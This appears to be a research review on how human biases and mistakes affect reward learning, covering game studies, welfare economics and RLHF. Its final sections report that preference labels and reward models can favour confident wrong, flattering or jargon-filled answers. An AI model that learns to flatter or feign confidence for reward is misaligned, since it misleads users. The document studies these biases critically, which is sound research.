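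This is better evidence than a good prediction, because players did better when the program acted on the inferred beliefs. But someone who knows the physics perfectly but reacts slowly will also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people know the real physics but find it too demanding to plan with. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might help any struggling player. Reddy and colleagues compared it only with no assistance, so their results can't separate these explanations, and there is no record of what the players believed.

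Reddy and colleagues used only simulated users to test whether their method could recover an unknown reward. Standard IRL failed when the users had mistaken beliefs about their environment. IRL succeeded when the program first learned those beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Learning the beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Hong and colleagues used human play to test how well a machine infers a goal. They collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people, trained one network to imitate them all, and treated that network as the true human policy. Its bias was whatever made it differ from a near-optimal player, so nobody had to choose or name the bias. The network tended to compensate poorly for gravity and crash before it had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was away from the middle.

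As in the simulations, the machine had to infer the pad's position. Its model of the human behaved like the network with probability α and like the near-optimal player the rest of the time. As α increased, the model fitted the network's behaviour better and the error in the inferred position shrank. Hong and colleagues got a similar result when they kept the near-optimal model fixed and made the demonstrator gradually more human.

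This extends their simulation results to a bias that nobody designed. However, the demonstrator was the network rather than the ten people, so a perfect human model was available and each step moved directly towards it. Researchers who study a real person might correct for gravity but introduce a new error about reaction time. Combining the ten players also hides any differences between them, which a machine helping one particular player would need to account for.

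### Where to serve

Professional tennis players have much more practice and much more reason to win than people in a game study. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) uses crowdsourced records of professional matches to study whether servers aim to the receiver's left, right or body. Its main analysis covers ten pairings of elite men on hard courts, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing.

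If both players choose optimally, all three directions should give the server the same chance of winning. If one were better, the server would gain by using it more. Anderson and colleagues first used the results of the serves to estimate how often each kind lands in and wins the point. They then used the players' choices to estimate the probabilities the servers seemed to believe. This second step needs a human model, and they compared three, which differ in whether the server tries to win with the current serve, the current point or the whole service game.

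The table shows five of the pairings. The middle column gives the share of service games the server would expect to win, given the beliefs the whole-game model infers.

| Server and receiver | Service games won | Implied by the inferred beliefs | With the best serve directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 94% |
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 88% |
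| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 87% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 76% | 88% |

The whole-game model can explain the servers' choices only by assuming they are too pessimistic about their own serves. On a standard measure that balances fit against complexity, it was the best model for only one of the ten pairings. The current-point model was best for four, the current-serve model for three, and a purely statistical description for two. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers' main problem is mistaken beliefs rather than poor planning. With accurate beliefs, planning one point ahead would do almost as well as planning the whole game.

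The inferred beliefs depend on which planning model is right, though, and anything the model omits distorts them. A server might be saving energy, or saving a surprise for a more important game later in the match. Under the whole-game model, either would look like a mistaken belief about which serves work.

Researchers also disagree about whether there is much of a mistake to explain. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, studied nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit optimal play very closely, and that higher-ranked players fit it better. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result partly to including serves at the body and allowing for the direction of previous serves. They also test the chance of winning the whole service game, which magnifies small advantages. If a server's share of points won rises from 50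 to 55 per cent, their share of games won rises from 50 to about 62 per cent. The predicted gains in the table assume that the receiver doesn't adapt, though Anderson and colleagues expect that receivers eventually would.

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, it can be hard to say whether a choice was a mistake, because that also requires knowing what would have happened after a different choice.

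### Doing a task or teaching it

People may behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is forbidden. A person who only wants to get somewhere takes the grass or the pavement equally often if both are allowed, and always takes the pavement if the grass is forbidden. A person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass when it is allowed. If the robot sees someone on the pavement, it assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden if it assumes they are just walking, and a probability of 1 if it assumes they are teaching.

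In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which assumption is safer. They call the first kind of person literal and the second kind pedagogic, and they name each robot after the kind of person it expects. They prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof assumes that a pedagogic person gets at least as good a result from a literal robot as a literal person would. It also assumes that each robot responds in the best way to the person it expects, so a literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one.

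The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. But treating a teacher as literal can still lower accuracy more than treating a literal person as a teacher. Suppose the literal robot is right 70 per cent of the time with either kind of person, while the pedagogic robot is right 99 per cent of the time with teachers and 65 per cent with everyone else. These figures satisfy the theorem, but treating a teacher as literal lowers accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the opposite mistake lowers it by 5.

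Milli and Dragan tested the theory on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which sixty people recruited online moved around a grid of coloured tiles. Participants gained 10 points for reaching the goal. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants received two cents per point. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and they also earned the points that person scored. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

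The robots had to infer which of the eight reward functions each participant had. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with participants who were teaching. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with the teachers, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from the model.

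One reason may be that some people in the teaching group didn't teach. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0 per cent of that group better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the other group. In simulation, this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot's. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so most of the result remains unexplained.

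### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each move could be either literal or pedagogic. It predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model did, but the robot's guesses about the reward were no more accurate. This is stronger evidence than ordinary held-out tests provide that better prediction need not lead to better reward inference, because here the models predicted the moves from the correct reward.

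Milli and Dragan prove that a human model that better predicts actions can be worse at inferring goals. Their example has two goals, A and B, and three actions. Of the three people with goal A, two take the first action and one takes the second. Of the six people with goal B, two take the second action and four take the third. One human model matches these proportions exactly. Another swaps the proportions for goal B, so it predicts that people with that goal take the second action twice as often as the third.

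The second model predicts behaviour less well. But only the second action leaves any doubt about the goal, and two of the three people who took it had goal B. A machine that starts at even odds and sees this action will still be at even odds under the first model, whereas the second model favours B by 2 to 1. If we multiply the probabilities that each model gives to these three people's true goals, we get 0.125 for the first model and 0.148 for the second. (The published figure for the second model has an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the conclusion, but the claim is correct.)

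However, the example depends on a second error. The machine assumes that the two goals are equally common, but B is twice as common in the data, and the second model's mistake partly offsets this error. With the right starting odds, the first model scores 0.148 and the second 0.128. Improving the human model can therefore make the inference worse when another assumption is wrong, as is usually the case in practice.

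### What people compare

When people compare two short clips of behaviour, the usual human model applies the two-option Boltzmann formula to each clip's total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by the clip's regret. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

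regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that the agent could still get from that position. Suppose a delivery van pays 1 for every step. One clip shows it moving two steps towards its destination, and another shows it moving two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first.

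Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a game of this kind. The van earned $50 for a delivery and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and its other costs depended on the road. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The final dataset had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could test both human models without learning a reward function. They fitted only a scaling factor to each. On held-out comparisons, the average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the total-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The difference is modest, but neither model could have scored near zero, because any answer of "same" has a log loss of at least 0.69.

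Knox and colleagues also hid the rewards and tried to learn them from the comparisons. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the total-reward model, and without these, that model led to worse driving than random moves. Whether a wrong human model does harm can therefore depend on which questions people answer.

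*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, examines what happens when people judge by regret but a machine assumes they judge by total reward. The machine then mistakes each action's shortfall from the best action for the action's reward. This shortfall equals the true reward after shaping, with h(s) in the shaping formula set to the value V of each state. The learned reward still leads to the right route while the roads stay the same, but it can fail when they change, as the logarithm of Alice's policy did.

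The regret model assumes that people expect perfect driving after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with whatever standard of driving people actually expect. Someone may prefer a short road along a cliff if they trust the driver and a longer road if they don't.

They recruited 259 people and, after quality checks, analysed 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. In the answers they gave with extreme confidence, people who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small,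 and the third group did not differ significantly from either.

Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about the car's abilities. But they didn't assign values to speed and safety, so the crash may instead have made people care more about safety. People who had seen the crash were more negative in written comments about the skills the car needed, which supports the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second. Paying people for fast journeys and charging them for crashes could separate the two explanations better.

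If beliefs do affect comparisons, wrong beliefs can produce worse behaviour. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that moved at random half the time. It scored −7.36 when the simulated judge knew this and −8.45 when the judge expected perfect play. But accurate beliefs weren't always best. An agent that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 1.47 when the judge knew this and 3.11 when the judge expected perfect play.

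### Do players want what the rules say?

An assigned goal is a ground truth only if people adopt it. The Lunar Lander players rated their understanding of how to complete the task 6.42 out of 7 on average, so they probably knew the goal. But they rated their enjoyment of the game without assistance only 3.92, and a bored player may not try hard to land. In the tile game, crossing a dangerous tile cost 4 cents. Someone who crossed one to finish sooner would seem to have made a mistake, but may have valued the time more than the money.

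Researchers sometimes use the assigned goal to decide whose data to keep. Knox and colleagues removed anyone who preferred the van to hit a sheep, because they took this as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention. They were probably right in most cases, but someone who preferred the collision because it was funny would have understood the game and wanted something other than the assigned goal. Removing such people makes the assigned goal look like a more accurate description of what participants wanted than it was for everyone who took part.

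If the assigned goal is wrong, the fitted human model will contain mistakes that the person doesn't make. For example, a player who is careless out of boredom may seem to believe that the game runs slowly. A machine that later used this model to interpret the same person's driving could correct for an error the person doesn't make.

Changing the stakes would help to check whether people cross dangerous tiles by mistake or to save time. If they stop when each tile costs them a dollar, they were probably trading points for time. If they continue, a mistake becomes more likely. We still have to assume that people want the money, but that is easier to accept than assuming they want nothing else.

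### From games to other decisions

Misjudging how a spacecraft will move is little evidence that someone will also misjudge how long a thesis will take. The bias that Reddy and colleagues inferred consists of a few numbers about the physics of one game. It may reflect a broader tendency, since they cite a classic finding that people underestimate inertia when they predict how objects move. Knowing about that tendency would help a machine assist people in steering a boat or a robot arm, but it wouldn't help a machine decide whether a student who missed a deadline wanted to finish on time.

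None of these experiments tested whether a bias measured in the task also affected decisions in which people chose their own goals, and their results give some reason to doubt that it would. In the tile game, people moved differently when they knew that somebody would learn from them, and in the driving study, a single video changed people's comparisons. If such small changes matter within one task, a model of how people behave in a game may not hold for their decisions about a career or a marriage.

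Researchers could measure part of this transfer by estimating a person's biases in one game, using them to infer a hidden goal in a very different game, and comparing the result with an inference that ignored the biases. They could then repeat this with tasks more like ordinary life, such as planning a household budget with set priorities. But once people choose their own priorities, there is no assigned score to check the inference against, and somebody has to judge which of their choices were mistakes.

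## Human judgement as the standard for mistakes

When nobody has assigned a goal, researchers can still ask people what counts as a mistake. Most people would say that a student who missed a deadline misjudged how long the work would take, and that someone who put salt in their coffee meant to add sugar. Researchers can score a human model by how closely it agrees with judgements like these.

Each judgement depends on a normative assumption, which in the coffee example is that hardly anyone wants it salty. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's mistakes even though the proof applies to human observers too.

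This shows that observers share premises, but not that the premises are true or where they come from. Armstrong and Mindermann say that people don't learn these premises from observation, but people could learn many of them from parents and friends if they started with enough to understand what others told them.

Their poker example shows that we assume people can usually get what they want when nothing is hidden from them. A player calls Bob's bet either to win money or to flatter him by losing. To find out which she wants, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds a hand that she knows would win, we conclude that she isn't playing for money. But a player who wanted the money and always did the opposite of what served her would fold too. We ignore this possibility because of our assumption.

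### Observers of Alice's walks

Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at working out each other's preferences in simple, familiar settings, so they compared their program's conclusions with those of human observers. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian cafe, and they knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. One group then saw the walker set off for the cafe but stop at a donut shop. The other group saw the walker reach the cafe by a longer route that avoided the donut shop. Both groups rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The first group rated giving in to temptation highest and the second rated avoiding temptation highest, ahead of a wish for variety or a simple liking for donuts or long walks.

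People who knew less about the walker gave different explanations. In a second experiment, 31 people explained the donut walk and 40 explained the detour, without having seen any earlier walks. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, they suggested that the walker might not have known about a closer donut shop, or might have gone to a noodle shop and found it closed. The program's three most likely kinds of explanation for each walk matched theirs. But the judgement depends on what the observers know, since people who knew the walker's habits saw weakness of will in the same walk that others often explained by ignorance.

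In a third experiment, 50 people inferred a preference from the three walks described earlier, two ending at a donut shop and one at the cafe. Twenty-seven of them (54 per cent) chose the cafe, and the program gave it a probability of 0.59. These figures are close, but a constant prediction of 0.5 would have been slightly closer to the human result. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent margin of 7 percentage points, which seems to be the standard error. If each person gave one answer, the margin should be about 14 points. With either margin, the result is compatible with an even split. The experiment still shows that many people don't just count visits, since that would favour donuts.

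The names of the restaurants may also have influenced people. Donuts are a common example of temptation, and observers might have judged the same walks differently if the walks had ended at two noodle shops. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard.

### Observers of blunders

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied how people infer the goal of someone who fails to reach it. In their model, a person can make mistakes by confusing the goal with a similar one, planning only a few steps ahead, or slipping while carrying out a plan.

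In their first experiment, observers watched a player move through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one film, the player used a key on the first of two doors leading to the red gem without collecting the other keys, and got stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, observers recognised that the player wanted the red gem, although they could see the player would never reach it. A Boltzmann model assumes that people plan all the way to the end, so it shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the player could still reach without a key.

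In the second experiment, a player stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the player spelled "paer", observers inferred that the word was "pear". The Boltzmann model favoured words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to reach from there.

Across all the films, the correlation between the new model's probabilities and the observers' average answers was 0.87 for the maze (18 observers) and 0.86 for the blocks (27 observers). These correlations were higher than the Boltzmann model's overall, though the Boltzmann model did slightly better on slips in the maze. The researchers chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with these same answers, but the new model still did better under most other settings.

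Observers were worse at recognising the mistakes themselves. After the last two films, Alanqary and colleagues asked whether a mistake had occurred. When one had, 81 per cent of observers noticed it in the maze and 70 per cent in the block task, but they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. People can therefore infer a goal without knowing what went wrong, so a human model can match their inferences about goals and still be wrong about the mistakes.

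These observers earned more money for giving the right answer a higher probability. But the researchers had designed the films by hand to illustrate the mistakes in their model, so the right answer was the goal they had in mind. They also excluded seven of the 52 people they recruited, for failing comprehension questions or scoring too few points. Excluding low scorers removes careless people, but it can also remove people who interpreted a blunder differently from the researchers.

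### When observers share a bias

A model's agreement with observers is good evidence about how people judge mistakes, but it is evidence about the mistakes themselves only if the observers are usually right.

Suppose 100 people stop at the donut shop on their way to the cafe, and 30 of them are giving in to temptation. If observers tend to see weakness of will whenever somebody eats a donut, they might say that 60 of the 100 made a mistake. A model that matches their judgements perfectly will be wrong about at least 30 people. Asking more observers won't help, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between observers.

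Researchers can look for such a bias by testing observers on cases with a known goal, as Alanqary and colleagues did. But observers who are good at inferring which gem a player wants may not be able to tell whether a stranger regrets their choice of lunch.

### Do people accept the rules of rational choice?

A standard based on human judgement also needs people to agree about what is rational. Economists and psychologists have long tested this with a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a version by the statistician Leonard Savage. The table shows what each gamble pays, depending on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn.

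| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3 because the chances of winning are similar and the prize is much bigger. Together, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle, which holds that a choice shouldn't depend on outcomes that are the same for both options. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do gambles 3 and 4. On the remaining tickets, the choice between gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between gambles 3 and 4, so someone who prefers gamble 1 should also prefer gamble 3.

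Savage made the usual choices himself. After laying the gambles out by ticket, he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and said that he had corrected an error. But the principle shows only that the two original choices are inconsistent. Savage could also have kept gamble 4 and switched from gamble 1 to gamble 2. A machine that invests somebody's savings would need to identify which choice was the mistake, because the first correction implies that the person is cautious and the second implies that they are bold.

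Other people don't think they have made an error. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, showed them arguments against what they had chosen, and let them choose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern. Some people changed their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann count this as a further difficulty, because the same person gives different answers about what is rational before and after hearing an argument.

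More recent evidence is mixed. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to report which rules they wanted their choices to satisfy, then gave them lottery choices that could break those rules. Eighty-three per cent wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and three-quarters of them then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34 per cent of the violators changed their choices, 16 per cent gave up the rule, and the other half did neither.

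*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) concludes that concerns about bias in Nielsen and Rehbeck's method are justified. The researchers could clearly classify about half of the participants in their own experiment. Of these, 24 per cent never violated a rule, 24 per cent did so only by mistake, and 52 per cent violated at least one rule on purpose. Deliberate violators therefore made up at least a quarter of all participants.

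The same pair of choices can be a mistake for one person and a considered preference for another. A human model that always treats such choices as biased would correct some that people don't want corrected.

### Whose judgement counts?

Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller (1984), who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite evidence that intuitions about rationality vary between cultures, and that the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. A decomposition based on such judgements would partly reflect the judge's background, and even how the questions were asked.

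Asking the person who made the choice doesn't solve this. People are worse at seeing their own biases than other people's (the bias blind spot), so Alice might sincerely deny that the donut tempted her. An outside observer doesn't have that blind spot about Alice, but may be wrong about what she values.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue that being rational means meeting the standards of justification that a particular community enforces. They point out that some academic disciplines prefer logical argument and others prefer narrative. If they are right, a choice could be a mistake by one community's standards and reasonable by another's, so a human model would have to specify whose standards it uses.

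Their main argument is that their theory explains social behaviour with fewer assumptions than theories of rational choice do. Even if some standards of reasoning vary, others may not. Infante and colleagues give the example of customers who pay more than they need to for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing, and it is hard to imagine a community that would defend this.

### Which choice shows what someone wants?

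Welfare economists face a similar problem when they try to determine whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally treated choices as evidence of preferences, but experiments have shown that choices depend on details that seem irrelevant. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so there seems to be no good reason for the difference, but the experiment can't show which value is too high or too low.

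Infante and colleagues summarise several proposals for dealing with such conflicts. Bernheim and Rangel, in papers from 2007 and 2009, separate the objects people choose from "ancillary conditions", such as the wording of a question or the position of food on a counter. A planner treats these conditions as irrelevant to what is good for the person. If someone chooses one object over another under all conditions, the planner counts it as better for them. If the choices conflict, the planner accepts that there is no answer. Suppose one person gave both values for the mug. The planner would then count the mug as better than $3 and worse than $8, but could not say whether it is better than $5.

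Bernheim and Rangel narrow these gaps by discarding choices that people make when something impairs their attention, thinking or ability to act on their decisions. To do this, we have to judge what counts as an impairment. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick something unhealthy in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than after lunch. If hunger distorts judgement, we should discard the afternoon choices and deliver a healthy snack, but if people who have just eaten can't imagine being hungry, we should discard the after-lunch choices and deliver an unhealthy one.

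Kőszegi and Rabin (2007, 2008) look for mistakes in people's beliefs. They assume that people prefer more money to less and a higher chance of a good outcome to a lower one. Suppose Maya sees a fair coin land heads five times. She then prefers a bet that pays $10 if the next toss is tails to a ticket that pays $10 with a known probability of 60 per cent. Under their assumptions, she must think that the probability of tails is above 60 per cent, which is a mistake. With the correct belief she would choose the ticket, so they would conclude that she really prefers it.

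The tennis study inferred servers' beliefs in a similar way, but the servers' goal was known from the rules of the game. Maya, however, might simply enjoy backing tails, in which case her choice wouldn't reveal a mistake. The method also needs a true probability to compare with the person's belief, and there is no such figure for how much someone ought to want a coffee mug.

### The inner rational agent

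Infante and colleagues use the term "preference purification" for the attempt to recover what people would choose if they made no errors. They object that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain why a prominent display attracts attention or why losses feel larger than gains, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would arrive at a complete and consistent set of preferences.

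Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who eats in a cafeteria and picks whichever of cream cake or fruit is displayed more prominently. The behavioural economists Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein suggest that Joe's real preference is what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise exactly like Joe.

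SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts settle which is better for him, he has the self-control to choose the better option. But they may not, because no formula converts health and enjoyment into a single score. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the display. Infante and colleagues argue that he would break no rule of reasoning by taking it, so his choices could depend on the display just as Joe's do.

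If a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and we would have no way of knowing which he would pick. It would be a stretch to call this Joe's real preference.

The same objection applies to methods that fit a model of biases and then remove them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to a survey. They propose fitting a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then removing both distortions. Infante and colleagues reply that people who make the Allais choices know the probabilities, because the experimenter has just told them. If you asked them how likely a 1 per cent outcome was, they would say 1 per cent. Choosing as if they had misjudged the probability doesn't show that they did.

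Reward learning often uses the same approach, modelling a person as a rational planner with a fault. Chan and colleagues made biased agents by changing one part of a rational planning equation. The researchers had written both the planner and the fault, so correcting for the fault could recover a goal the agent really had. If people don't work this way, a model of the same form could fit their choices well and still recover a reward function that nobody has.

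Infante and colleagues don't object to using such a model as a simplification. A doctor has to decide somehow, and could make the patient's answers consistent without claiming to have discovered what the patient wanted all along. They also accept that what people want is fairly clear in some cases, such as energy tariffs. But if they are right about Joe, there is no fact about whether he prefers cake or fruit, so no human model can be correct about it. This is close to Christiano's suspicion that what a person wants may be badly defined.

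### Preferences without an inner agent

Some defenders of preference purification don't claim that everyone has a complete set of preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of Infante and colleagues' targets, supports removing the effects of mistakes but denies that sound reasoning always ranks every pair of options. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

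*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be a coherent version of the preferences the person already has, which answers the complaint that psychologists have found no inner agent. However, coherence alone often leaves several possibilities. For example, valuing the mug at $3 in both situations is as coherent as valuing it at $7 in both.

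*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles for inferring what is good for people from their choices. The first is that what is good for someone shouldn't depend on context. The second is consumer sovereignty, which roughly means respecting what people choose. They can't both hold for Joe, whose choices change with the display. Respecting every choice would mean that cake is better for him on some days and fruit on others, so to get one answer for all days we have to overrule some of his choices.

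Researchers could test whether people have a settled preference by asking them to value a mug in both situations, pointing out the difference, and asking for a single figure. If people settle on much the same figure whichever question comes first, there may be a stable preference to recover, but if the figure depends on the order, they are probably making it up on the spot. People might construct even a stable figure only when asked for it, but a machine could at least rely on it.

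A missing preference isn't always a problem for a machine. If Joe has no settled preference between cake and fruit, serving either one doesn't go against what he wants. The harm comes from inventing a preference and imposing it on him, for example by banning cake. He may still clearly prefer either food to going hungry. A machine could act on the clear preferences and leave the others open, much as Bernheim and Rangel's planner does.

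But some unsettled choices are too important to leave open. How much people save for retirement depends partly on details of how they enrol in a pension scheme. A machine that manages someone's pension has to pick an amount, and if the person has no settled preference, a better human model won't help it choose.

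## Preference labels for training language models

Most people who use a language model use one trained partly by reward learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a model on examples of good answers. They then show people a question with two answers and ask which is better. They use these preference labels to fit a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before this step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls RLHF the predominant method for aligning large language models.

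The reward model normally relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula is Boltzmann rationality for two options with β = 1, after dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)). Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, but the usual method relies on the same formula.

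The human model behind RLHF therefore does not account for systematic bias. If raters consistently favour long, confident or flattering answers, the formula treats those qualities as something people want.

### A confident wrong answer

Suppose raters compare answers to factual questions. When two answers differ only in whether they are correct, raters pick the correct one 65 per cent of the time, because they don't always know the answer and rarely look it up. When two answers differ only in tone, they pick the confident one 70 per cent of the time. The formula converts these figures into log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 points for being correct and log(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 points for sounding confident. If the two effects add up, a confident wrong answer scores 0.23 points more than a hesitant correct one. Collecting more labels would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

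Training then magnifies the difference. If λ is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(difference in score / λ). Suppose the language model originally writes the hesitant correct answer four times as often as the confident wrong one. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 9.8, so the model writes it about 2.5 times as often as the hesitant correct one. A confident correct answer would score higher than either, but the model can't always produce one.

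The raters in this example may like a confident tone for its own sake or because they take it as a sign of accuracy, and they produce the same labels either way.

### What the labels favour

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in seven widely used datasets. They trained a program to find regular differences between paired answers, then estimated how each difference affected an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. The table gives some of the results.

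| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, with criticism left out | +12 |
| Reddit | Definitive and unqualified | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |

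These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues don't claim that the features caused the choices. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so we can't tell from their figures which of these preferences are mistakes. Someone who asks for encouragement, for example, may well want the criticism left out. The last two rows also suggest that people don't have a uniform preference for certainty that could be corrected. Certainty made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit but less likely in PRISM, where many conversations were about contested subjects such as abortion and religion.

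The evidence on length is also mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several datasets in which raters tended to choose the longer answer, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest effect in the data it examined. In *Search Arena* (2025), users of AI search tools favoured answers with more citations. This preference is sensible if the citations support the claims, but it is a bias if users respond only to the number of citations.

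Some labels may not reflect a settled preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page that asked for an explanation secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. They noticed only 9 per cent of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many raters held their preferences loosely enough to defend either answer. It doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because people made their choices before the swap.

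### Reward models with biases of their own

A reward model can have a stronger bias than the people who supplied its labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular training set. The labels favoured an answer with a list or similar structure over one without 65.5 per cent of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without 54.4 per cent of the time.

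The researchers then used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the reward models and language-model judges tested disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people slightly disfavoured answers that exaggerated a feature, while the reward model clearly favoured them.

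One explanation is that answers with jargon in the training set were often better in other ways, and the reward model attributed some of their quality to the jargon. In that case, a human model that corrected for a rater bias towards jargon would be correcting a bias the raters didn't have. By contrast, people and reward models mostly agreed in favouring lists.

Wu's results also suggest that some of the bias comes from the reward model. When Wu flipped half of the labels at random, which left no information in them, the reward model still tended to give longer answers higher scores. The correlation with length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels. Flipping a tenth of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so the usual accuracy check would probably miss errors on that scale.

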